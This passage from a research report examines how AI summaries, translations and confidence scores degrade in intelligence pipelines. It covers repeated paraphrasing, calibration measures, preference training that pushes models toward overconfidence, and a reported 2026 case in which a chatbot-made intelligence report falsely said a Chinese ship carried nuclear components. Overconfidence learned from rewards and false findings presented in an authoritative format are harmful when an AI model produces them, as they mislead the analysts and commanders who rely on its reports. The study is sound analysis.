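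Belem and colleagues also paraphrased the same texts repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical examples sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In scientific texts, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. The medical results are again probably the better guide to intercepts, but nobody has run this test on an intercept.

The largest of these experiments involved editing rather than retelling. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and reversible editing tasks, such as splitting an account ledger by category and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original document after each round trip. After ten round trips, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had preserved 80.9% of the content by the researchers' measure, and GPT-5.4 had preserved 71.5%.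 GPT-5.4 was still losing content after 50 round trips, though more slowly.

The damage was very uneven. Most round trips were almost perfect, and about 80% of the loss came from occasional failures that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs had at least one such failure. If intelligence pipelines behave in the same way, the "7 facts in 40" from the opening example would mean that most reports were fine and a few were badly wrong, rather than that every report was slightly wrong. A reviewer who sampled a handful could easily see only good ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly changed it, and changes are harder to spot in a report of the expected length.

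These experiments let us check the multiplication formula against real chains. The predictions in the table assume that every step does the same damage as the early ones, independently of the other steps.

| Experiment | Early result | Prediction from multiplication | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, five best models | About 97% right on one try | 60% right 16 times in a row | 85.8% |
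| Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% of medical texts surer after one paraphrase | 67% surer after five | 40% |
| Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% preserved after one round trip | 72% after ten | 80.9% |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 94.3% preserved after one round trip | 56% after ten | 71.5% |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | 9 of 26 items left after 20 steps | None left after 100 | 8.8 left |

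Errors grew in the chains, but more slowly than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the most easily lost content disappears in the early stages, so what remains is more likely to survive the later ones. Another, for the paraphrases, is that a later version can weaken a claim that an earlier one strengthened. An agency can therefore treat the formula's prediction as a pessimistic estimate, provided it measured each stage on the kind of input that stage will get in practice.

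The slowdown helps little in a pipeline with four or five stages, since much of the damage happens at the start. This suggests that an agency would gain more from protecting hedges and source descriptions in the first translation and the first summary than from adding a careful model at the end. Newer models should also make fewer errors to begin with. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, the score after ten round trips rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

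### Summaries of summaries

When a document is too long for a model to process in one pass, software often splits it into parts, summarizes each part and then summarizes the summaries. Another method keeps one running summary and updates it as new material arrives. An agency that follows a smuggling network through hundreds of calls might use either. With both methods, the model that writes the final version may never receive the original calls.

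Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how passing notes between copies of a model affects learning, using six models and 56 small text games. Each game had hidden rules that its designer could state in full in 300 characters. In the basic chain, eight copies of a model played one round each. Each copy read a note of up to 300 characters from the copy before it and wrote a new one for the next. For comparison, a single copy played all eight rounds and remembered everything. For most models, the chain had learned about as much after eight rounds as the single copy had after four.

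Liu then changed what the writer of each note could see. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, it averaged 1.65 out of 5 in the later rounds of the basic chain. Its score rose to 3.47 when the writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, although the next player still got only 300 characters, and to 4.29 when players received the full record instead of a note. So most of this loss came from writing notes based on other notes, and a smaller part from the length limit. Access to the record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

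Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped a lot, probably because longer notes had room for observations whose meaning was not yet clear. Summaries of intercepts could easily lose such observations too. A caller's odd remark about flour may seem unimportant until a second caller uses the word in the same way three weeks later, and by then a running summary may have dropped the first remark.

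The notes also show that errors were seldom corrected along the chain. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 87% to 89% of cases for the two strongest models. If it stated a rule wrongly, the next note corrected it in only 16% to 20% of cases and repeated it in 49% to 60%. The notes still improved overall. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30% of the rules correctly after the first round and 50% by the fifth, because every player had a round of its own to learn from. An analyst who compares a report with satellite images has similar fresh evidence, as does a linguist who replays the recording, but most stages of an intelligence pipeline do not.

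Hardly anyone has published end-to-end measurements of errors in a real intelligence pipeline, which would be better evidence than games and news articles. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but the review found only one system for open-source intelligence whose developers had measured it across the whole process. They reported a rate of 4%, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce.

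### One intercept counted as three sources

An error can also grow through repetition, even if its wording never changes. Suppose one model writes a gist of the cousin call, another includes the call in a daily digest, and a third mentions it in a weekly review of the region. An analyst asks a chatbot about deliveries on Thursday, and it finds three documents reporting the same delivery. If none of them identifies the call as its source, the analyst may conclude that three sources have confirmed the delivery.

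Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Say the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a delivery will come on Thursday, which is a probability of 10%. Suppose also that a report like this one is four times as likely to turn up if a delivery is coming as if it isn't. That ratio of 4 is called the likelihood ratio, and the analyst multiplies the odds by it:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or about 31%

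If three reports are independent, the analyst can multiply by 4 three times:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or about 88%

The three summaries are not independent. Once the analyst has the first, the other two would read much the same whether or not a delivery was coming, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and the estimated probability of a delivery should stay at about 31%.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability | ICD 203 term |
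|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 1 to 9 | 10% | very unlikely |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% | unlikely |
| One report and one equally strong independent source | 16 to 9 | 64% | likely |
| Three summaries of one call, wrongly treated as independent | 64 to 9 | 88% | very likely |

The mistake moves the judgment from "unlikely" to "very likely", skipping two bands. It would probably also raise the analyst's stated confidence. All three summaries could be accurate, and checking each one against the recording would then find no errors.

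Extra summaries have some value if different models make them separately from the recording. Agreement between them is then evidence that the translation is right, though it is weaker evidence than it looks if models tend to fail on the same passages, as they did in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. It is also evidence only of what the man said, not of whether the cousin's rumor is true.

Having the models discuss the call does not solve this problem. *PACE* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to groups of agents and shows that when they all have the same input, communication cannot add information to it. Communication can still help a model that has not made full use of the input. A debate among three models might therefore produce a better interpretation of "wenn", but the analyst would still have only one source.

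Separate intercepts can cause the same problem, as with the two callers in the last section who had both heard about the delivery from the cousin. Software can group summaries of the same call if each one carries the intercept's serial number, but it can't tell from the number that two callers share a source. The shared source is visible only if the gists keep the words "my cousin heard".

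## Whether a model's confidence can be read on intelligence scales

A gist that keeps the words "my cousin heard" helps an analyst judge how far to trust the claim. Software can add a number, such as "confidence 92%", which looks more exact. An analyst in a hurry might report that number as "very likely", which describes likelihood, or as "high confidence", which describes the analyst's grounds, though the number may not support either.

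### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if 70% of the statements it calls 70% likely are true, and likewise for every other percentage. Researchers can't judge this from a single statement, so they collect many and count how many are true at each percentage.

Suppose a model calls 200 statements "very likely", which under ICD 203 means 80 to 95%. Between 160 and 190 should be true. A reviewer finds that only 140 are, or 70%, so the model's "very likely" matches "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. A reviewer who checked only 20 statements could easily have missed this, because even if each had an 80% chance of being true, 14 or fewer would be true about one time in five.

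The next table adds two more phrases to this invented test.

| Phrase | Middle of the ICD 203 band | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | 87.5% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 17.5 points |
| likely | 67.5% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 7.5 points |
| roughly even chance | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability of each group along the bottom and the share that came true along the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. "Very likely" and "likely" would both fall below the diagonal here.

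Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |share trueₘ − stated probabilityₘ|

N is the total number of statements and nₘ is the number in group m. For the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.175 + 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10. This value depends on how researchers divide the statements into groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also point out that a model can get an ECE close to zero by giving every statement the same probability. In this test 310 of the 500 statements are true, so a model that answered "62%" every time would have an ECE of zero, but its answers would not help anyone decide which calls to replay.

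The Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability pᵢ and its own outcome yᵢ (1 or 0), avoids that problem:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The 200 "very likely" statements score 0.24 if the model gives each one a probability of 87.5%, and would score better, at 0.21, if it gave each one 70%.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, criticize the common idea of judging analysts by their "batting average", which can reward false certainty. They imagine an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, has a 60% chance of staying in power that year. If her score is the probability she gave the actual outcome, an honest forecast averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Claiming certainty that he will stay averages 0.6, so she does better by hiding her doubt. Under the Brier score,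 where lower is better, the honest forecast averages 0.24 and false certainty averages 0.40.

Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct statement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A model can rank its statements well even if all its probabilities are 20 points too high. Such a ranking would be good enough for deciding which gists a linguist should check first, but an analyst who wants to write "likely" in a report needs the probabilities to be right.

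### Next-word probabilities, stated confidence and tone

People use "confidence" for three things a language model produces, and a model can be well calibrated on one but badly calibrated on another.

The most basic is the probability the model gives its next words. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens it used gives the probability of the whole output y, given the input x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

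These probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks for them, but they describe wording. If each of ten tokens had a probability of 90%, the sentence has a probability of only about 35%, even when its meaning is in no doubt, because the model could have expressed the same thing in other words. Researchers can correct for length by taking the tenth root, which gives 90% again. They can also turn the problem into a question with a short answer. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, let a model write an answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

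confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, the confidence in "Yes" is 90% (0.72 out of 0.80). Calculating this requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not give to users of commercial models.

A user without access to a model's next-word probabilities can ask it how sure it is and get a number or a phrase. The model generates "92%" token by token, like the rest of its text, so nothing forces the figure to match those probabilities. The figure isn't arbitrary, though. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that a model computes it while writing the answer, stores it internally and retrieves it when asked. But the same paper cites a finding that the internal signal for whether an answer is right is largely separate from the one for how much confidence to state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness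 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match. This cut calibration error substantially in every model tested, so models seem to contain better information about their errors than their stated confidence reflects.

The third sense is tone, from which readers infer confidence without asking the model for it. The model's choice between "will" and "may" can reflect its source, its own uncertainty or just the usual style of such reports. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found only a low correlation between models' internal uncertainty and the hedges they use. A summary without hedges is therefore poor evidence that the model's uncertainty about the recording was low.

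### What training on human preferences changes

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. It does best when its probabilities match how often each token comes next, so this stage favors calibration. Developers then train it on human preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

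Xie and colleagues explain why this distorts next-word probabilities. Training shifts the model's probability toward whichever output earns slightly more reward, until the model is close to certain. Friedman and Zeckhauser's arithmetic applies almost unchanged. Suppose "when" is the right translation of "wenn" in 60% of similar sentences, "if" is right in the other 40%, and each right answer earns a point. A model that writes "when" 60% of the time and "if" 40% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, while one that always writes "when" earns 0.6. Training for points therefore removes the 40% probability of "if", which would have given a linguist reason to listen again.

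Preference training also affects the confidence score a model states. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested favored answers with high confidence scores, though to different degrees, and that models trained with human feedback consistently overstated their confidence. If raters like confident answers, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, preference training probably makes a model's tone more confident too, but researchers have measured this less directly.

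Studies differ on which stage of training most harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that teaching a model to follow instructions caused most of the damage, and that later training on human feedback added little. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compared training methods on an artificial task with known probabilities. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, pushed the model's predictions to the extremes and gave an ECE of 0.24. Other methods, including the older PPO, stayed below 0.01. This conflicts with the account by Xie and colleagues, who expect PPO to cause overconfidence too.

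What developers reward probably affects a model's calibration more than which method they use. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models became most overconfident when they were rewarded only for correct answers. They became well calibrated when the reward included a Brier-type score for their stated confidence. Overconfidence therefore seems to result from rewarding accuracy alone, rather than being an unavoidable property of language models.

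### From early results to current models

Early research was fairly encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest models at the time gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". This is a concern for work on intercepts, where the right answer to "What is being delivered?" is often that the speaker did not say.

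Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of the problem. The adjustment raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A power of one half, for example, turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into about 91% and 9%. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later showed that human-feedback training had worsened that model's calibration.

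Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that asking such models for a probability often gave better-calibrated confidence than using their next-word probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling answers repeatedly. On trivia questions, asking cut calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. It helped less on questions designed around common misconceptions, where GPT-4's error was still 0.350.

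Those models are now several generations old, and the developers of newer ones disclose less. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none of the reports gave a calibration result.

Independent tests show that many recent models still overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. On the ICD 203 scale, 88% falls under "very likely" and 79% under "likely".

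The average combines very different results across tasks. Most of the models were underconfident on reading-comprehension questions from a US college entrance exam, which is probably a good sign for summarizing a clear written message. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and when judging whether someone else's answer was right or made up. Using one model to check another's gists would be similar to that last task.

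Michael and colleagues also built a test in which they could vary the difficulty and calculate the correct probability. A model had to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, then state the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the correct probability averaged 9.6%. Across the whole test, models that reason before answering were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

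ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest in the test, was last with 0.367. Most of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

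A quarter of the questions had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually recognized this and stated 25%. This is encouraging because a caller's meaning can be just as unknowable. But the questions gave the models four options and asked for a probability, while a request to summarize a call does neither.

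The most discouraging recent result comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six frontier models had to identify a teenager's answer from the text and state their confidence. For five of them, confidence was either no useful guide to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly and consistently between models, so a high figure mainly reflected which model had produced it. The task is narrow and unusual, but analysts also need to work out who is speaking from how they talk. An agency that compares "92%" from one company's model with "75%" from another's may only be comparing how high each model tends to set its confidence.

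Confidence figures from small models deserve particular suspicion. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. These are the models that a unit could run on its own equipment near a front line. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, but none of these studies tested them, and none used intercepts.

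### What "likely" means to people and to models

Intelligence officers discovered long ago that they disagreed about what words for probability meant. A 1951 US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it at the CIA, meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed tying a few phrases to numerical ranges, an approach still used in ICD 203.

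Ordinary readers still disagree about what probability phrases mean. Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 phrases, with answers in steps of five percentage points. Someone who always gave the most popular answer for each phrase would match a randomly chosen participant only 27.6% of the time, and the average participant matched 17.6% of the time. Seven of the ten models tested beat the average participant, led by Gemini with 25.4% and GPT-4 with 24.4%. The models' answers also varied less than people's. So a model can be a fair guide to what most readers take a phrase to mean, but it may overstate how much they agree.

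The models were not as good at keeping their own knowledge out of their estimates. In one test, an invented speaker called common-knowledge statements, some true and some false, "likely", "possible" and so on, and the models had to estimate only how sure the speaker was. The six best models' estimates averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false, and for the word "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

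In another example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each describing a finding as "probable". The headline for the passage on human activity causing climate change said scientists "conclude" that it does, while the one for a passage linking vaccines to autism said the study "suggests" a "possible link". Most people would prefer those headlines, but the same tendency could replace a caller's "possible" with a stronger word whenever the claim fits what the model already treats as true. This evidence is from 2024. The later paraphrasing study by Belem, Wu and colleagues did not find the tendency, so newer models may be less prone to it.

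Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models with a survey of 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-4's probabilities differed significantly from people's for 12 of them. The differences between medians were:

| Phrase | GPT-4 and people, in English | GPT-4 in English and in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0 points | not among the large differences |
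| highly likely | 0 points | 10 points |
| likely | 15 points | not among the large differences |
| probable | 10 points | not among the large differences |
| unlikely | 10 points | not among the large differences |
| we doubt | 10 points | 40 points |

GPT-4 agreed with people at the top of the scale and on "about even", but disagreed more in between, where many intelligence judgments fall. ICD 203 treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms for a band 25 percentage points wide, so a difference of 15 points can move a judgment into the next band.

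The choice of language made little difference for most phrases but a large difference for a few. GPT-3.5's interpretations of "we doubt" in English and Chinese differed by 65 points. One possible reason is that *huaiyi*, a common Chinese verb for "doubt", can also mean "suspect", so a caller who uses it may mean that an event is unlikely or that he thinks it happened. ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the English-speaking survey group by 40 points on this phrase. An agency can't assume that a model tested on English hedges will interpret Chinese ones correctly. The study didn't cover Arabic, Pashto or Russian.

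Choosing a phrase to fit the evidence is a separate skill. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of 20 measurements and asked it to describe how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. It did better than random guessing, but it tended to keep the same phrase even when the researchers changed the level of uncertainty. Asking it to reason step by step helped little. A model that drafts key judgments could use only approved ICD 203 terms and still choose ones that don't fit the evidence.

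### How well analysts do

Analysts are a fair standard of comparison, and they judge likelihood better than their reputation suggests. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated overall. Where they missed, the analysts had mostly been too cautious, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

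Language models usually err in the other direction, toward overconfidence, especially on hard questions. A minister who has learned that an analyst's "likely" is a little better than it sounds would compound a model's overconfidence by reading its "likely" the same way. The comparison is limited because the Canadian analysts were forecasting events, while most model tests use quiz questions.

Analysts have done much worse with confidence levels. Kent's essay doesn't discuss confidence, according to the research paper released by ODNI. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in its sources, but dropped the pilot. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons gave confidence levels without explaining them. Senior readers complained about confusing statements, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national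 intelligence, told analysts to put probability and confidence in separate statements. The rule became part of ICD 203 in 2015, but agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

Emphasis can also convey confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser studied 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994 and some later ones. They report that the opening section of the 2002 Iraq estimate had 42 paragraphs supporting the main judgment and put the main objection in a two-paragraph box at the end. Human writers therefore have a problem with tone too. A model trained on old intelligence reports to assign confidence levels would also learn from labels that agencies applied inconsistently.

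### What a calibrated probability leaves out

Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, its probabilities would leave out most of what analysts should explain under ICD 203 when they state their confidence, namely how good the sources are and how sound the reasoning is.

Two estimates can both give a truck a 70% chance of arriving on time, one based on 7 on-time arrivals in 10 past trips and the other on 700 in 1,000. If the next five trucks are late, the first estimate falls to 47% (7 out of 15) and the second to 69.7% (700 out of 1,005). An analyst should therefore have low confidence in the first estimate and much higher confidence in the second. A commander who can wait a day needs to know this, because more information could easily change the first estimate. Neither the 70% figure nor a Brier score distinguishes the two.

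Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a related distinction between uncertainty in the input and gaps in the model's knowledge. A translation may be uncertain because nothing in the call settles what "wenn" means, or because the model's knowledge doesn't cover the local slang. Standard calibration scores combine both kinds of uncertainty. A linguist can look up the slang but can't resolve the ambiguity.

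There is also the question of what the model is confident about. Four different questions could lie behind "97%" on a report about the cousin:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which word should come next in the translation? | Nothing outside the model; this is a next-word probability |
| Did the man say this? | A linguist who replays the recording |
| Did the cousin hear it from someone who knows? | Other reporting on the cousin |
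| Will a delivery come on Thursday? | Watching the road on Thursday |

Take the analyst in the last section, who gave the delivery a 10% chance before the call and 31% after one accurate report. Suppose the model is 97% sure of its translation, and is right to be. If the translation is wrong, the report is worthless and the chance goes back to 10%. The overall probability is then:

0.97 × 31% + 0.03 × 10% ≈ 30%

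The model's 97% falls in the band for "almost certain", but it applies to the translation, and a delivery is still "unlikely". Being almost certain of what the man said barely changes how likely his cousin's rumor is to be true. He may also have been lying, or have known that someone was listening. A display that puts "97%" next to "delivery on Thursday", without labeling the figure as confidence in the translation, makes it easy for readers to mistake it for the probability of a delivery.

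Asking the model to check its own gist does not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research that found models significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. An agency could get a lower confidence figure by telling the model that someone else wrote the gist, even with no new information about the call.

### The case for using the numbers anyway

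Models have a large advantage over analysts because an agency can test them on thousands of old cases and correct their probabilities. The simplest correction is a lookup table. If a model's "very likely" statements come true 70% of the time, software can replace the phrase with "likely". Tian and colleagues tried this with the phrases GPT-4 used to express confidence. On science questions, its calibration error was 0.148 when they gave each phrase the probability people usually attach to it, and 0.028 when they used how often answers with that phrase had been right on a separate set of questions. On questions about common misconceptions, the error fell from 0.241 to 0.082.

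Further training can do the same for probabilities inside the model. Xie and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on correct examples, including reasoning it had written itself. This cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and made it better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. An analyst who makes 50 scorable forecasts a year needs four years to produce 200, and may have moved to another assignment by then. A model could process 200 old calls in minutes, although linguists would have to establish what the callers had said.

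These corrections work only for material like the test cases. Suppose the 200 "very likely" statements came from 100 Spanish calls and 100 Uzbek ones, and that 85 of the Spanish statements and 55 of the Uzbek ones were true. The total is still 140, so the lookup table would change every "very likely" to "likely". That would understate the likelihood of the Spanish statements and still overstate that of the Uzbek ones, which were true barely more than half the time. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022. Models that had learned to predict which trivia questions they could answer were poorly calibrated on arithmetic and code. An agency needs separate records for each language and type of call, and new ones whenever it changes models.

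The strongest evidence that models can produce usable probabilities about the world comes from forecasting contests. In summer 2026, the platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because a gap at least this large would be very common even if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

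The tie was between teams, and it depended on which bots were included. Four of the professionals individually beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points. An agency could not expect the same result from whichever model its staff happened to be using.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment disputes the result in a reply, *Not So Fast*, and argues that AI systems tied to market prices overreact to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. It also cited the large leads that professionals had held in Metaculus's contests, but the 2026 results have since made that argument outdated.

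These contests partly answer the objection about sources. A forecaster who believed every rumor would score badly, so a model that scores well must be discounting weak evidence somehow. It may be able to give the cousin's delivery 31% instead of 90% for much the same reasons a good analyst would. But a commander deciding whether to wait for a second report also needs to know which sources the forecast depends on and what would change it, and the score doesn't show either.

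Contest organizers also choose questions with clear answers and deadlines. They could ask "Will a delivery come on Thursday?" if someone could watch the road, but they would avoid "What did he mean by flour?" because it might never be settled. An agency could still run such a contest on its own closed cases by giving analysts and models the same gists and scoring both. It would need to keep the recordings so that linguists could check the gists for errors.

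## Whether analysts and commanders catch the errors

A linguist checking old gists for a calibration test can replay a recording as often as necessary, but people reviewing live reports have less time and often can't access the original. In the best public example of such a review, from the US military's war with Iran in 2026, officials caught an error after military planes were already in the air.

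### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said planes were in the air (one source gave both details). Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, in which one source calls the report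 "entirely false" and says it "almost started a war".

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of the steps in the most detail. The analyst started from intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, which came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst put this to a chatbot, which combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI a second time to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Normally a reporting officer writes up an intercept and an analyst later weighs it against other sources. Here one analyst with a chatbot seems to have done both jobs.

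| Step | What the step added or lost | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers the analyst's question | Added: nuclear weapons components | Comparing the answer with the manifest and with each source behind it |
| The analyst uses AI to write the report | Added: the look of ordinary intelligence. Lost: the fact that a chatbot had identified the cargo | A label on machine-made findings, and a second person who opens the sources |
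| The report circulates | Lost: most readers' access to the evidence | A request for evidence that did not come from the report |
| The military prepares to board | Added: personnel and planes, committed on false grounds | A closer look at how the analyst made the report, which stopped the operation |

The last column lists checks that might have worked. Some may have been tried and failed, since a supervisor could have read the report and approved it. The loss in the second row is also inferred from the fact that officials learned about the chatbot only when they looked into the report.

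The second step probably did as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, observes that the familiar format apparently made the finding look like a conventional intelligence product. Before language models, the format was also some evidence of care, because a trained person had usually spent some time writing the report. A model can produce the same format in seconds without that work. Readers who have learned to trust the format then have no reason to ask how the author reached the finding. The Israeli leaders were in a similar position, because their reports did not show whether a finding came from a person or a machine.

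### What nobody outside knows about the case

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a former senior US official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The wording of the intelligence report is also unknown, and this matters more. The report may have said that the ship was "likely" to be carrying nuclear components, given a confidence level, or stated the cargo as fact. If it did hedge, commanders prepared to board anyway, so better hedging by the model would not have been enough.

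All four sources are anonymous, and nobody in government has confirmed their account. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story to the Daily Beast, saying the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

Retellings of CNN's story disagree about whose mistake it was. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo in its summary line, but blames the chatbot in the AFP text below. Both are defensible, since the chatbot made the identification and the analyst sent it out. The headlines about a near-war have weaker support because they rest on one source's phrase, while CNN itself claimed that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict.

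The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, which may be right, but the public facts also fit other explanations. If the manifest listed "centrifuges", which hospitals and dairies also use, the chatbot could have wrongly inferred uranium enrichment from an accurate document. If somebody on an intercepted call said the crates might be for a nuclear program, the chatbot could have dropped the "might". All three errors could produce the same report. CNN described a false conclusion that spread in an authoritative format. This is not a documented case of a mistranslation or a faulty summary, though either could spread in the same way.

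### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is an obvious explanation for why the analyst missed the mistake, but the analyst may also have been in a hurry or had no easy way to open the sources behind the answer. Experiments can help separate these causes because the researchers know the right answers and control what each person sees.

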